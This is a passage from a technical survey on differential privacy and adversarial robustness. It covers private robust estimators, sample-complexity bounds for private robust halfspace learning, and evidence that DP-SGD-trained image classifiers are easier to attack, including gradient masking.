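Hopkins and colleagues found a polynomial-time version, one whose running time grows as a fixed power of the input size, for the mean and covariance of Gaussian data. They relax the score into one that a computer can evaluate, using the sum-of-squares method, which replaces a hard search for solutions to polynomial inequalities with a large convex optimisation problem. The set of candidates with a relaxed score of t or less is convex for every t, and standard algorithms can measure the volume of a convex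 set and draw random points from it. Their algorithm picks a score level, weighting each by its volume and its penalty, and then draws a uniformly random point from that level's set.

The resulting mean estimator matches the bound above up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm that also learns a Gaussian's covariance needs a number of records that grows as d², while earlier efficient algorithms that were both private and robust needed at least d^3.5. If an adversary replaces a small constant fraction of the records, the error of the new algorithms rises by roughly that fraction.

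Kothari and colleagues had earlier taken a different route, which modifies the robust estimator so that noise can be added to its output. The estimator they start from looks for a set of points that overlaps heavily with the data and has the properties that clean data would have. Many sets may qualify. For data from a Gaussian with variance 1, acceptable sets can have variances slightly above or below 1, so changing one record could make the estimator jump between them, and more data would not shrink the jump. They add three things:

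- The estimator gives each record a weight and chooses the most evenly spread weights that satisfy its constraints, so there is only one solution.
- A private selection step picks the assumed fraction of outliers from a range in which the solution barely changes.
- The noise follows the shape of the estimated covariance. If one variable has a variance of a million and another a variance of 1, equal noise on both would swamp the smaller one.

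This gives approximate DP in polynomial time, but the number of records needed grows as d⁸. In ten dimensions, ignoring constants, that is a hundred million records, compared with a hundred if the number grew as d². Even the better algorithms are mainly of theoretical interest, because the convex problems they solve are very large.

### From private back to robust

The converse follows from group privacy. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, apply it to the outcome "the estimate is bad". If an ε-DP algorithm fails with probability p on the clean data, it fails with probability at most

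$$p\,e^{\varepsilon k}$$

after an adversary replaces k records.

For example, a private median might choose among 400 candidates using 1,000 records, with ε = 1. An answer fails if fewer than 400 of the clean records are at or below it, or fewer than 400 are at or above it. A failing answer scores more than 100 below the best candidate, so He's bound puts the failure probability p on the clean records below 8 × 10⁻²⁰. After 20 records are replaced, the failure probability is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. After 40 it is at most 1.8%, and by 45 the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer gives a guarantee.

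The private median is more robust than the formula p·e^(εk) guarantees. Replacing 40 records moves any score by at most 40, so an answer that fails on the clean data must score more than 60 below the best on the corrupted data. He's bound gives such an answer a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, far below the formula's 1.8%. The formula is loose because it uses only the algorithm's privacy and failure probability.

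The formula gives a guarantee only when k is below ln(1/p)/ε, and under approximate DP the limit also depends on δ. To withstand corruption of 1% of a million records at ε = 0.1, an algorithm would need a failure probability below e^(−1,000). Running an algorithm many times and taking a typical answer usually makes failures rare, but here each run uses up more of the privacy budget. The best private estimators reach very small failure probabilities by other means, though many well-known ones do not. Georgiev and Hopkins give a fast method for estimating a mean with only s nonzero coordinates, which needs a number of records proportional to s²·ln(1/p). Dividing ln(1/p)/ε by that number shows that the method is guaranteed to withstand corruption of at most roughly 1/s² of the records, however small p is. With 100 nonzero coordinates, that is one record in 10,000.

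By combining the two directions, Asi and colleagues show that, for estimating a single number in a known range, the lowest possible error under ε-DP is within a constant factor of the lowest possible error with about ln(n)/ε corrupted records. This holds when both estimators are allowed a failure probability that shrinks as a power of n. With 10,000 records and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 92 corrupted records, or 0.9% of the data. Propose-Test-Release lost a factor of about 1/ε in error, so it could not establish such a match. In D dimensions, the two errors may differ by a factor of about D.

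The converse, that a private algorithm with a small enough failure probability is robust, also helps prove that private estimation is hard. When neither privacy nor robustness is required, a fast algorithm can estimate a mean in d dimensions with s nonzero coordinates from about s·ln(d) records. Fast robust algorithms need about s² records, assuming a variant of the planted clique conjecture (that no fast algorithm can find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network). Fast private algorithms with a small enough failure probability therefore need about s² records too. With s = 100 and d = 10,000, that is about 10,000 records, compared with about 900 when neither property is required.

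### Where the equivalence fails

When the problem is to learn a whole distribution instead of a few parameters, approximate DP does not guarantee full robustness. Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, call a class of distributions learnable if some finite number of samples is enough to approximate any member of the class. They prove that a class learnable under pure DP is also robustly learnable. A class learnable only under approximate DP is still learnable when an adversary adds bad data, but not necessarily when the adversary removes good data.

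Their counterexample starts with a class that nobody can learn from any finite number of samples. They then alter each distribution so that a small share of its samples land on one special point, whose location encodes which distribution it is. A learner can now identify the distribution from that point under approximate DP. An adversary who deletes the samples at the special point leaves the learner with the original, unlearnable problem.

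Pure DP rules out such classes. A class is learnable under pure DP only if, for any given accuracy, a finite list of distributions covers it. A learner can search that list for the best match even when the data is corrupted. None of this contradicts Georgiev and Hopkins, whose bound for approximate DP covers a number of changed records that depends on δ rather than a constant fraction of the data.

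Dwork and Lei started from a more basic limit, which is that an estimator can be accurate on corrupted data only under assumptions about the clean data. If half of a population has an income near zero and the other half near a million, a few records can decide where the median falls, so no estimator can reliably find it. Kothari and colleagues also point out that a robust estimator only has to resist outliers, whereas a private one must hide the ordinary records too. They therefore had to make their estimator more stable before they could add noise to it.

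### Bayesian estimation

In Bayesian estimation, the analyst starts with a prior, a distribution describing what is known before seeing the data, and updates it using the data. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extended the reduction to this setting. It gave the first polynomial-time private algorithms for estimating Gaussian means and for linear regression whose mean squared error approaches the best possible without privacy, including the constant factor.

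The extension is surprising because the private algorithm must get close to the average of this particular dataset, and the average is the standard example of a non-robust statistic, since one extreme record can move it anywhere. Estimating the true population mean is not enough. When the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance σ² in every direction, the best non-private estimate is the sum of the records divided by n + 1/σ², which is the ordinary average shrunk towards zero. Chen and colleagues designed a robust estimator of the average of the data before corruption, which is possible because Gaussian data contain no extreme records. They then applied the reduction of Hopkins and colleagues to it.

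They also found a gap between the error achievable with unlimited running time and the error achievable in polynomial time. For σ around 1/√n, the unavoidable error is of order √(d/n), which is 0.1 for d = 100 and n = 10,000. At ε = 1, privacy adds an error of about d/(εn) = 0.01 if running time is unlimited. Their polynomial-time algorithm adds a further d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2)·n^(3/4)), about 0.03. They give evidence that no fast algorithm can avoid this extra error when the permitted failure probability is exponentially small in d. This evidence rests on a widely used heuristic for judging which statistical problems are hard, not on a proof.

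### Changed test inputs

Like DP itself, these results limit the effect of changed records. They don't cover changes to test inputs, which arise only when someone uses the estimated mean or covariance to classify.

Suppose the hospital's classifier uses 100 features that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each feature averages 0.1 for diseased patients and −0.1 for healthy ones. The best classifier adds up the features and checks the sign of the total, which is right 84% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by ρ = 0.1 can make the two groups look identical, which cuts the accuracy of any classifier to 50%. At ρ = 0.2, the sign rule is right only 16% of the time. These figures assume that the hospital knows both averages exactly without using any patient records, so estimating the averages more accurately or more privately could not improve them.

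## How much more data a private and robust classifier needs

The hospital in the last example knew its patients' averages in advance, but a real hospital has to learn its classifier from patient records and needs to know how many are enough. *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on that number for linear classifiers. Privacy and robustness together can require far more data than either alone.

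### Linear classifiers with a margin

A halfspace is a classifier with a flat boundary. It labels an input x by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of x's features weighted by the vector w. Ghazi and colleagues scale every input to length at most 1 and let the attacker move it by up to ρ in the ℓ2 norm. If w has length 1, the absolute value of ⟨w, x⟩ is the distance from x to the boundary, so the attacker can flip a correct label only if that distance is at most ρ.

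They assume that some unknown halfspace classifies every input correctly and that each input is at least a distance γ, called the margin, from the halfspace's boundary. A (γ, 0.9γ)-robust learner receives records from any distribution that satisfies this assumption and, with high probability, returns a classifier that an attacker who can move each input by up to ρ = 0.9γ can fool on at most a small fraction α of new inputs. With γ = 0.1, the attacker can move an input by up to 0.09. A (γ, 0)-robust learner's classifier only has to be accurate on unchanged inputs.

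The gap between 0.9γ and γ matters because no finite number of records would be enough if a private learner had to return a halfspace that was robust at the full radius γ.

A proper learner must return a halfspace, while an improper learner may return any function, such as a nearest-neighbour rule or a vote among many halfspaces.

The table gives the number of records needed to meet each requirement when ε and α are fixed and d, the number of features, is at least 1/γ². It omits constants and logarithmic factors.

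| Requirement | Records needed | With d = 784 and γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness alone | 1/γ² | 100 |
| Privacy alone (pure or approximate DP) | 1/γ² | 100 |
| Robustness and pure DP | d | 784 |
| Robustness and approximate DP, proper learner | √d/γ | 280 |

An image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Doubling its height and width would give 3,136 pixels. At the same margin, the last two figures would rise to 3,136 and 560, while the first two would stay at 100.

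### Why privacy alone does not depend on the number of features

A private learner does not always need more data as d grows, even though DP-SGD adds noise to every coordinate. In *Efficient Private Algorithms for Learning Large-Margin Halfspaces*, Nguyễn, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2020) multiply every record by a random matrix that reduces it to about 1/γ² coordinates. This roughly preserves lengths and angles, and therefore the margin. The matrix does not depend on the data, so it uses no privacy budget. They then train a private classifier in the smaller space and translate its weights back to the original features. This takes about 1/(αεγ²) records.

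Translating the classifier back to the original space makes it less robust. Suppose the matrix reduces 784 features to 100. Its transpose stretches a weight vector of length 1 to a length of about √(784/100) = 2.8. An input that scored 0.1 in the small space keeps its score, but its distance from the boundary in the original space is that score divided by 2.8, or about 0.036. The classifier labels the input correctly, yet an attacker with a radius of 0.09 can flip the label. As the number of features d grows, the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

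### The packing argument for pure DP

Ghazi and colleagues prove that this problem affects every pure-DP learner, including improper ones. They construct many distributions that require different classifiers, then use group privacy to show that a learner with too few records cannot do well on all of them.

1. Choose K vectors of length 1, w₁ to w_K, that are nearly perpendicular, so that the inner product of any two is between −0.01 and 0.01. In d dimensions, K can be exponentially large in d.
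2. For each vector, define a distribution with two equally likely inputs. The input 1.01γ·wᵢ has the label +1, and −1.01γ·wᵢ has the label −1. The halfspace with weights wᵢ classifies both with a margin of 1.01γ.
3. Let Gᵢ be the set of classifiers that an attacker with radius 0.9γ fools less than half the time on distribution i. Since there are only two inputs, a classifier in Gᵢ must never be fooled. It must answer +1 everywhere within 0.9γ of the first input and −1 everywhere within 0.9γ of the second.
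4. No classifier belongs to both Gᵢ and Gⱼ. The point halfway between 1.01γ·wᵢ and −1.01γ·wⱼ is about 0.71γ from each. Gᵢ requires the answer +1 there, and Gⱼ requires −1.
5. Suppose the learner, given n records from distribution i, returns a classifier in Gᵢ with probability at least 1 − ξ. By group privacy, that probability is still at least (1 − ξ)e^(−εn) on an empty dataset.

The empty dataset is the same for all K distributions. Since the sets Gᵢ do not overlap, their probabilities on it add up to at most 1:

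$$K(1-\xi)e^{-\varepsilon n}\le 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln K + \ln(1-\xi)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Because ln K grows in proportion to d, the learner needs on the order of d/ε records.

Step 4 requires an attacker. Without one, a single halfspace with weights halfway between wᵢ and wⱼ would correctly classify the inputs of both distributions, which would lie about 0.71γ from its boundary. A private learner could return this halfspace without revealing which distribution its records came from.

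The 784 in the table leaves out constant factors. Step 4 still works if the inner products are as large as 0.58. With 784 features, at least e⁶⁶ vectors satisfy this, so the argument requires about 66 records at ε = 1 and 660 at ε = 0.1. The formulas describe how the number of records needed grows, but they do not give the number to collect.

Ghazi and colleagues also prove that about d/ε records are enough when d is at least 1/γ². Their learner uses the exponential mechanism to choose among all weight vectors of length 1, scoring each by how many training records it classifies with a margin of at least 0.95γ. An earlier analysis of the same idea gave a bound larger by a factor of ln(1/γ), which is 2.3 at γ = 0.1.

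### The fingerprinting argument for approximate DP

The packing argument fails when δ is positive. In the example above, the probabilities in step 5 are around e^(−66), or 2 × 10⁻²⁹, which is far smaller than an additive δ of 10⁻⁵. For approximate DP, Ghazi and colleagues use a method named after fingerprinting codes, which let a publisher trace a pirated copy to the buyers who leaked it.

In a simple example, each record is the result of flipping d coins with unknown biases once each, and an algorithm must return a vector that lines up with the biases. It has to learn about the biases from its records, so its output also lines up with those records. The total alignment with the n records is roughly d, or d/n per record, while the alignment with a record outside the data is only about √d, by chance. If n is much smaller than √d, an outsider can tell who was in the data by comparing their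 records with the output, which DP forbids. With d = 784 and n = 10, the alignment is about 78 for a record in the data and about 28 for one outside it.

Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman proved a precise version of this in 2017. Ghazi and colleagues connect it to classification by giving every record the label +1. A halfspace that classifies most of these records with a constant margin must line up with the biases, so a private learner needs about √d records to find one. (They first discard the rare records that would violate the margin assumption.)

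The construction for a smaller margin puts many such problems side by side. Ignoring constants, γ = 0.1 gives 100 problems with about 8 features each. Each record belongs to one problem and is zero in the other problems' features. A single halfspace can solve all 100 if it gives each problem's solution a weight of 1/10, which reduces the margin to a tenth. Each problem needs about √8 = 2.8 records, for a total of 280. In general, there are 1/γ² problems that need γ√d records each, for a total of √d/γ.

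The proof uses the weight vector in the learner's output, so it applies only to proper learners. The lower bound also lacks the upper bound's factor of 1/ε, because Steinke and Ullman proved their theorem for ε = 1.

### The DP Batch Perceptron

To match this lower bound with a fast algorithm, Ghazi and colleagues modify the perceptron, a method from the 1950s that corrects its weights whenever it makes a mistake. Their DP Batch Perceptron starts with all weights at zero and repeats four steps:

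1. Draw each record into the batch independently with probability p.
2. Find the records in the batch that the current halfspace misclassifies or leaves within 0.95γ of the boundary.
3. Count them and add Laplace noise to the count. If the result is low enough, stop and return the current weights, scaled to length 1.
4. Otherwise, add y·x to the weights for each of these records, where y is its label (+1 or −1), and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.

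Without the noise, the algorithm stops within about 1,250/γ² rounds. Suppose m records fail the check in each round, and let w* be the unknown halfspace with margin γ. The inner product ⟨w*, w⟩ grows by at least γm per round, since w* classifies every record with that margin. Once w is long enough, its length grows by at most 0.96γm per round, because the current halfspace gave each failing record a margin below 0.95γ. Since the inner product grows faster but can never exceed the length, the algorithm must stop.

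The noise can disrupt both quantities. Its component along w* has size about σ, which must be small compared with γm. Its total length is about σ√d, and m must be larger than this to keep the noise from lengthening w too much. The batch therefore needs about √d + 1/γ records, which is 38 in the running example. With p ≈ γ, the dataset needs ten times as many, about 380.

Each round uses the records only through the count and the sum of the y·x vectors. Inputs have length at most 1, so adding or removing one record changes each of these by at most 1, and the algorithm needs no clipping. Sampling multiplies each round's ε by about p, and the total over T rounds grows only like √T. Ghazi and colleagues set p = 1/√T, so the two effects cancel and σ can stay at roughly 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. DP-SGD follows the same q√T/σ pattern, where q is the sampling rate. The algorithm makes about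 1/γ passes through the data, whereas the earlier private method with the same sample complexity made about n.

The proof's explicit formula for dataset size includes a term of 10¹⁰/(α²γ²), which is 10¹⁴ records for α = γ = 0.1, too large to be a practical guide. The privacy guarantee does not depend on that part of the proof, so it holds for a dataset of any size.

### Experiments on handwritten digits

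Ghazi and colleagues tested the algorithm on MNIST and USPS, a smaller digit dataset. They trained one halfspace per digit for one pass through the data and predicted the digit with the highest score. They left out the stopping rule and tuned the batch size and the margin. For comparison, they used DP-SGD to train a small convolutional network for 60 passes, without adversarial training.

For the halfspaces, a formula gives the exact distance at which each prediction changes, so their robust accuracy holds against every attack within the radius. No efficient formula exists for the network, so it was attacked with PGD instead.

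| ε | MNIST (δ = 10⁻⁵) | USPS (δ = 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Similar clean accuracy; the network loses accuracy much faster as the radius grows | Same pattern as MNIST |
| 1 | Network starts ahead; halfspaces overtake it at larger radii | Same pattern as MNIST |
| 2 | Network starts ahead; halfspaces overtake it at larger radii | Network stays slightly ahead at most radii |

A stronger attack could only lower the network's robust accuracy, so the halfspaces' lead on MNIST is at least as large as measured, and the network's lead on USPS at ε = 2 might disappear. But the two models differ in both architecture and training algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from margin-based training and how much from using a linear model.

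A further test suggests that the linear model matters. Ghazi and colleagues first transformed the images with random features that approximate a Gaussian kernel, which lets a halfspace draw curved boundaries. Clean accuracy rose, especially on MNIST, but robust accuracy fell quickly and dropped below the network's. Their formula gives only a lower bound on these classifiers' robustness, which may explain part of the drop.

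### The cost of each requirement without a margin

The margin assumption is strong, and a single mislabelled record can violate it. Recent work drops this assumption and measures separately how much more data robustness and privacy require.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) shows that robustness alone requires no extra data. The result covers any class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It holds for every distribution and for any rule about which changes the attacker can make. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, about (VC dimension)/α records are enough, the same as for ordinary learning. An independent paper proved this part slightly earlier. For halfspaces through the origin, the VC dimension is d, so 784 features and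 α = 0.1 give about 7,840 records, up to constants.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner has to be improper, because earlier work found an attack rule that defeats every proper learner for one class with VC dimension 1. Their learner trains a robust classifier on each subset of the data and takes a majority vote. This procedure is deterministic, so it offers no differential privacy.

Privacy alone can require much more data. Racca, Sanyal and Singhal (2026) note in *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* that, without assumptions about the distribution, no private algorithm can learn halfspaces over real-valued inputs from any finite number of records. Learning becomes possible if each feature takes one of N values, but Dharangutte and Sanyal (2026) prove in *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* that approximate DP then requires on the order of d·log\*N records, even for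 improper learners. Here log\*N is the number of times the base-2 logarithm must be applied to N to get below 2, which is 3 for the 256 brightness levels of a pixel. The upper bound they list is about d^2.5·log\*N. For 784 pixels, the two formulas give about 2,400 and 52 million. *Private Component-by-Component Learning* (2026) describes the number of extra records that privacy requires here as unresolved.

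Under some assumptions about the data, privacy can again require relatively few extra records. When the inputs are Gaussian and the labels arbitrary, Racca and colleagues find a halfspace whose error is at most a constant times the best possible error, plus α, from about d/α² + d/(εα) records. With d = 784 and α = 0.1, the first term is 78,400, and the privacy term is 7,840 at ε = 1 and equals the first at ε = 0.1. Their guarantee covers only unchanged inputs.

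Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning*, assume a margin for all the data except some outliers. Using features from pretrained networks, they found that a halfspace could separate two CIFAR-10 classes after they removed about 0.1% of the images. Their private learner does not require the outliers to be identified. It also does not require the margin as an input, while the algorithm of Ghazi and colleagues does. Its error is about 1/(γ²εn) plus the share of outliers divided by γ. With 0.1% outliers and γ = 0.1, the second term is 1%. This result also covers only unchanged inputs.

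So without privacy, robustness doesn't increase the number of records needed in the distribution-free setting. When there is a margin, privacy adds little to the number needed for ordinary accuracy. The extra records in the table for halfspaces with a margin come from requiring both privacy and robustness.

### The open case

Ghazi and colleagues left one large gap, for improper learners (those that can return any function) with approximate DP. The best algorithm needs about √d/γ records, but the best lower bound is 1/γ², which already applies to privacy alone. With d = 784 features and γ = 0.1, the algorithm needs about 280 records and the lower bound is 100. With a million features, the algorithm needs about 10,000 and the lower bound is still 100. If 1/γ² records are enough, such a learner could be both private and robust with almost no more data than privacy alone requires.

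No later paper appears to have closed the gap as of December 2026. Of the two proof methods, packing fails when δ is positive, and fingerprinting needs a weight vector to examine. Dharangutte and Sanyal's method, which adds up the data needed for independent problems contained in a larger one, does cover improper learners with approximate DP, but they apply it to learning without an attacker. Hanneke and Shaeiri's result, in which improper learners succeed, suggests that an improper learner that needs little data may be possible here, though adding privacy would need a new idea.

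### Protecting attributes instead of whole records

Another way to reduce the data needed is to weaken the privacy guarantee. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studies per-attribute privacy, where ε₀ limits the effect of changing one attribute of one person's record. Each input has d attributes, each +1 or −1, and the attacker can flip up to a fraction γ of them. The learner randomises the labels, then uses the exponential mechanism to choose a halfspace, with a score that falls gradually as inputs get closer to the boundary. The fall is spread over roughly γd attribute flips, so changing one attribute has little effect on the score. This offsets the growth in the number of candidate halfspaces as d increases, so the sample bound does not depend on d.

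The per-attribute bound still depends steeply on the margin γ. Ignoring constants, its main term is 1/(ε₀²α²γ⁴), while the bound for whole-record privacy grows linearly with the number of attributes d. With α = γ = 0.1 and ε₀ = ε = 1, the per-attribute bound is about a million records for any number of attributes. The whole-record bound is about 30,000 records for 784 attributes and reaches a million only at around 43,000 attributes. With a wider margin of γ = 0.3 and 784 attributes, per-attribute privacy needs fewer records, about 12,000 compared with about 19,000 for whole-record privacy.

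The saving comes with a much weaker privacy guarantee. The privacy loss for k attributes of the same person is bounded only by kε₀, so with ε₀ = 1, the bound for a whole record of 784 attributes is ε = 784. That may be acceptable for a survey with unrelated questions, but it offers little protection for a scan in which hundreds of pixels show the same tumour.

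## Why networks trained with DP-SGD can be easier to attack

The bounds for halfspaces apply to learners that must return a robust classifier, but most private networks are trained with plain DP-SGD, which does not optimize for robustness. Networks trained without privacy are already easy to fool, and private ones have usually been easier still, at least on handwritten digits, where most of the evidence comes from. The difference depends on the noise and the clipping norm, and some private networks only appear robust because their gradients are a poor guide for constructing attacks.

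### Private and ordinary networks on MNIST

*Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets) compares the same small convolutional network trained on MNIST with SGD and with DP-SGD. The private run used σ = 1.3 and C = 1, which gives ε below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The ordinary network scored 99.1% on unchanged test images and the private one scored 96.5%. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 80.4%, and the private one's to 60.9%, under 40 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, a tenth of the brightness range.

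The private network's lower clean accuracy explains little of this gap. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the ordinary network still classified about 81% correctly under attack, and the private one 63%. At a radius of 0.3, both networks scored 1% or less, so privacy made a visible difference only when the attack was weak enough for the ordinary network to resist.

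Tursynbek and colleagues also estimated the average ℓ2 distance from test images to the nearest decision boundary. It was 1.97 for the ordinary network and 1.65 for the private one. The private network was also less accurate on images with corruptions that weren't designed to fool it, such as blur and fog. Across 31 kinds of corruption, its average accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 90.7% for the ordinary network. Changes in brightness alone reduced the private network's accuracy to 27.6%, while the ordinary network scored 96.7%.

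Their evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker. The private network's clean accuracy was 70.1% and the ordinary network's was 81.3%. They considered this gap too wide for a useful comparison under attack, so they compared distances to the decision boundary, which were about 11% shorter for the private network. But the reported distances are larger in the ℓ∞ norm than in the ℓ2 norm, which is impossible for distances to the nearest boundary, so at least some of these figures must be wrong or mislabelled.

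### Noise and the clipping norm

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, tested many more combinations of σ and C on MNIST, using a custom network and a version of LeNet, a classic design for reading digits. They attacked 1,000 test images that each network had classified correctly, so differences in clean accuracy do not directly affect the results.

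They state σ and C for each run but not ε. Their batch size and number of epochs nearly match those of Tursynbek and colleagues, so σ = 1.3 should again mean an ε of about 5 or less. The value of ε does not depend on C, but the noise is proportional to C, so raising C from 1 to 10 at a fixed σ adds ten times as much noise without improving privacy. A higher C also lets longer gradients through, but if most gradients have length 2, raising C from 2 to 10 gives five times the noise and almost no extra signal.

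The table shows results for two attacks. The boundary attack starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, using only the network's predicted labels. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradients to search for the smallest change that fools the network. Its columns give the ℓ2 size of the change needed to fool it on every image, so a lower figure means a less robust network.

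| Training | Boundary attack success at ℓ2 radius 1, LeNet | Same, custom network | Carlini-Wagner change, LeNet | Same, custom network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 27.5% | 19.1% | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 38.5% | 21.6% | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| σ = 3, C = 1 | 40.9% | 26.0% | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| σ = 0, C = 10 (not private) | 41.2% | 17.0% | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 57.2% | 86.9% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
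| σ = 3, C = 10 | 91.5% | 93.6% | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With a clipping norm of C = 1, private training made LeNet somewhat easier to attack and had mixed effects on the custom network. When Boenisch and colleagues doubled C to 2, the boundary attack succeeded slightly less often on the private LeNet with σ = 1.3 than on the ordinary one (76% against 79%), and clearly less often on the private custom network than on the ordinary one (71% against 83%). At C = 10, the noise severely damaged both networks. Training with C = 10 and no noise did far less damage, so the clipping norm matters mainly because it scales the noise.

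Both groups trained their MNIST networks at a single learning rate of 0.05. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites their findings and a later analysis by Zhang and Bu, who showed that private models can also be robust.

### Gradient masking

Tursynbek and colleagues also found private networks that seemed more robust than expected. With a clipping norm C of 3 or higher, accuracy under FGSM levelled off as the attack radius grew, and it did so at higher values for larger C. They took this as a sign that privacy and robustness need not conflict, and suggested that gradient noise might help training find more robust solutions.

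Boenisch and colleagues offer a different explanation, gradient masking. A network's gradients are masked if they are too small, too large or too erratic to guide an attack, even though adversarial examples exist close by. Gradient-based attacks then fail, so the network looks robust.

A linear classifier with two classes shows how large weights can cause masking. Suppose the classifier gives an image a score of 2 for the correct class, which means a probability of 88%. Multiplying all its weights by ten leaves the decision boundary where it was, so the same changes to the image still fool the classifier. But the score is now 20, and the probability is so close to 1 that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds it to 1. The loss and its gradient become zero, so PGD leaves the image unchanged.

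Researchers use several checks to detect gradient masking. If the gradients are reliable, PGD should succeed more often than attacks that use only predicted labels or adversarial examples transferred from another network. More steps or a larger radius should also help the attacker, until every image is misclassified.

Some of the private networks showed signs of gradient masking. On the custom network with σ = 2 or 3 and C = 10, PGD's success rate at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 leveled off below 100% after about ten steps. The boundary attack, which needs no gradients, fooled the same networks on every image at an ℓ2 radius of 2. Adversarial examples transferred from other models also worked especially well against them. LeNet showed no such plateau at any setting, so masking depends on the architecture as well as on σ and C.

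To produce masking on purpose, Boenisch and colleagues then trained the custom network with σ = 2 and three combinations of clipping norm and training length.

| Training | Carlini-Wagner change needed | Boundary attack success at ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, 50 epochs | 1.20 | 19.1% |
| C = 5, 50 epochs | 1.34 | 95.3% |
| C = 6, 40 epochs | 1.64 | 80.7% |
| C = 7, 20 epochs | 1.82 | 82.7% |

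These three private networks are more robust than the ordinary one when judged by the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the boundary attack succeeds against them at least four times as often. The Carlini-Wagner attack eventually fooled all three on every image, but some of its examples for the last network were completely black, so the attack had erased the digit instead of making a small change. Most of the gradients in these networks were exactly zero, and the rest were extremely large.

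The Carlini-Wagner figures for the custom network in the earlier table may therefore also overstate the robustness of privately trained models, since that attack follows gradients too. The boundary attack avoids this problem, but it searches slowly and may miss some adversarial examples.

### How noise gets into the weights

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) offers a theory of why DP-SGD's noise would make a network easier to attack. In its setup, each input has two patches of d numbers, one containing a pattern that identifies the class and the other containing only random noise. The network has m filters for each class, each a vector of weights that it compares with both patches.

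An ordinary gradient step changes the filters in directions that come from the training data. DP-SGD also adds random noise to every weight, so each filter gradually picks up a pattern that has nothing to do with either class. If an attacker adds a perturbation Δ to the input x, the network's score for class k becomes

$$F_k(x+\Delta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\langle w_{k,r},x^{(j)}\rangle+\langle w_{k,r},\Delta^{(j)}\rangle\Big).$$

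Here w_{k,r} is the r-th filter for class k, x^{(j)} and Δ^{(j)} are the j-th patches of the input and the perturbation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The attacker controls only the filter's inner product with Δ^{(j)}. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ρ, this product can be as large as ρ times the sum of the absolute values of the filter's weights, so a perturbation of the same size can have more effect when the weights are larger.

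Noise can leave accuracy on clean images almost intact while making the network much easier to attack. For example, suppose a class pattern is 1 in the first of 100 positions and 0 everywhere else. A filter whose weights match the pattern has a response of 1 to it, and an attacker who can change each input value by at most ρ = 0.05 can reduce that response by at most 0.05. If noise moves each of the other 99 weights to 0.2 or −0.2, the response to the unchanged pattern is still 1. But the absolute weights now add up to 20.8, so the attacker can reduce the response by 20.8 × 0.05 = 1.04, which brings it below zero.

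The noise at each step is independent, so its accumulated effect on a weight grows with the square root of the number of steps. With Boenisch and colleagues' settings (a learning rate of 0.05, batches of 250 and 12,000 steps), and if nothing pulled the weights back, the noise would move a typical weight by about 0.03 at σ = 1.3 and C = 1, and by about 0.66 at σ = 3 and C = 10.

Xu and Chen prove that an attack raises their upper bound on the test loss by at most a constant times

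$$\left(\frac{TC}{m}+\frac{\sqrt{Td}\,s}{m}+\sqrt{d}\,s_0\right)\rho\,d^{\,1-1/p},$$

where the attacker is limited in the ℓp norm, s is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient and s₀ is that of the initial weights. The three terms bound how much the clipped gradients, the privacy noise and the starting weights contribute to the size of the filters. For a fixed privacy budget, a longer run needs more noise per step, with s growing like √T. The noise term then grows in proportion to T.

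The theorem has two limitations as an explanation. It gives an upper bound on the damage the noise could do, but doesn't prove that a private network is less robust than an ordinary one. It also concerns the loss, which can rise without any change in accuracy under attack. For example, this network has no constant terms, so multiplying every weight by ten would leave its predictions unchanged, and the same perturbations would fool it. Larger weights make the network easier to attack when they grow in directions unrelated to the class, as in the example with 100 weights.

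Two observations by Boenisch and colleagues fit this account. The changes that PGD made to digits were grouped into regions for the ordinary network, but looked more like random noise as training became more private. Gradients in the first dense layer of the custom network also ranged from about −200 to 200 after private training, compared with −10 to 10 after ordinary training. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) suggests that clipping and noise also contribute by slowing training and leaving the network with less smooth decision boundaries.

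### Xu and Chen's attack results

Xu and Chen trained LeNet on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both with ε = 3, δ = 10⁻⁵ and C = 0.1. They attacked the networks with PGD at a radius of 4/255 (about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1). To weaken the class pattern relative to the privacy noise, they padded each image with background and shrank it back to its original size. A higher padding ratio means a smaller digit or object.

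| Padding ratio | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 95% | 58% | 3% |
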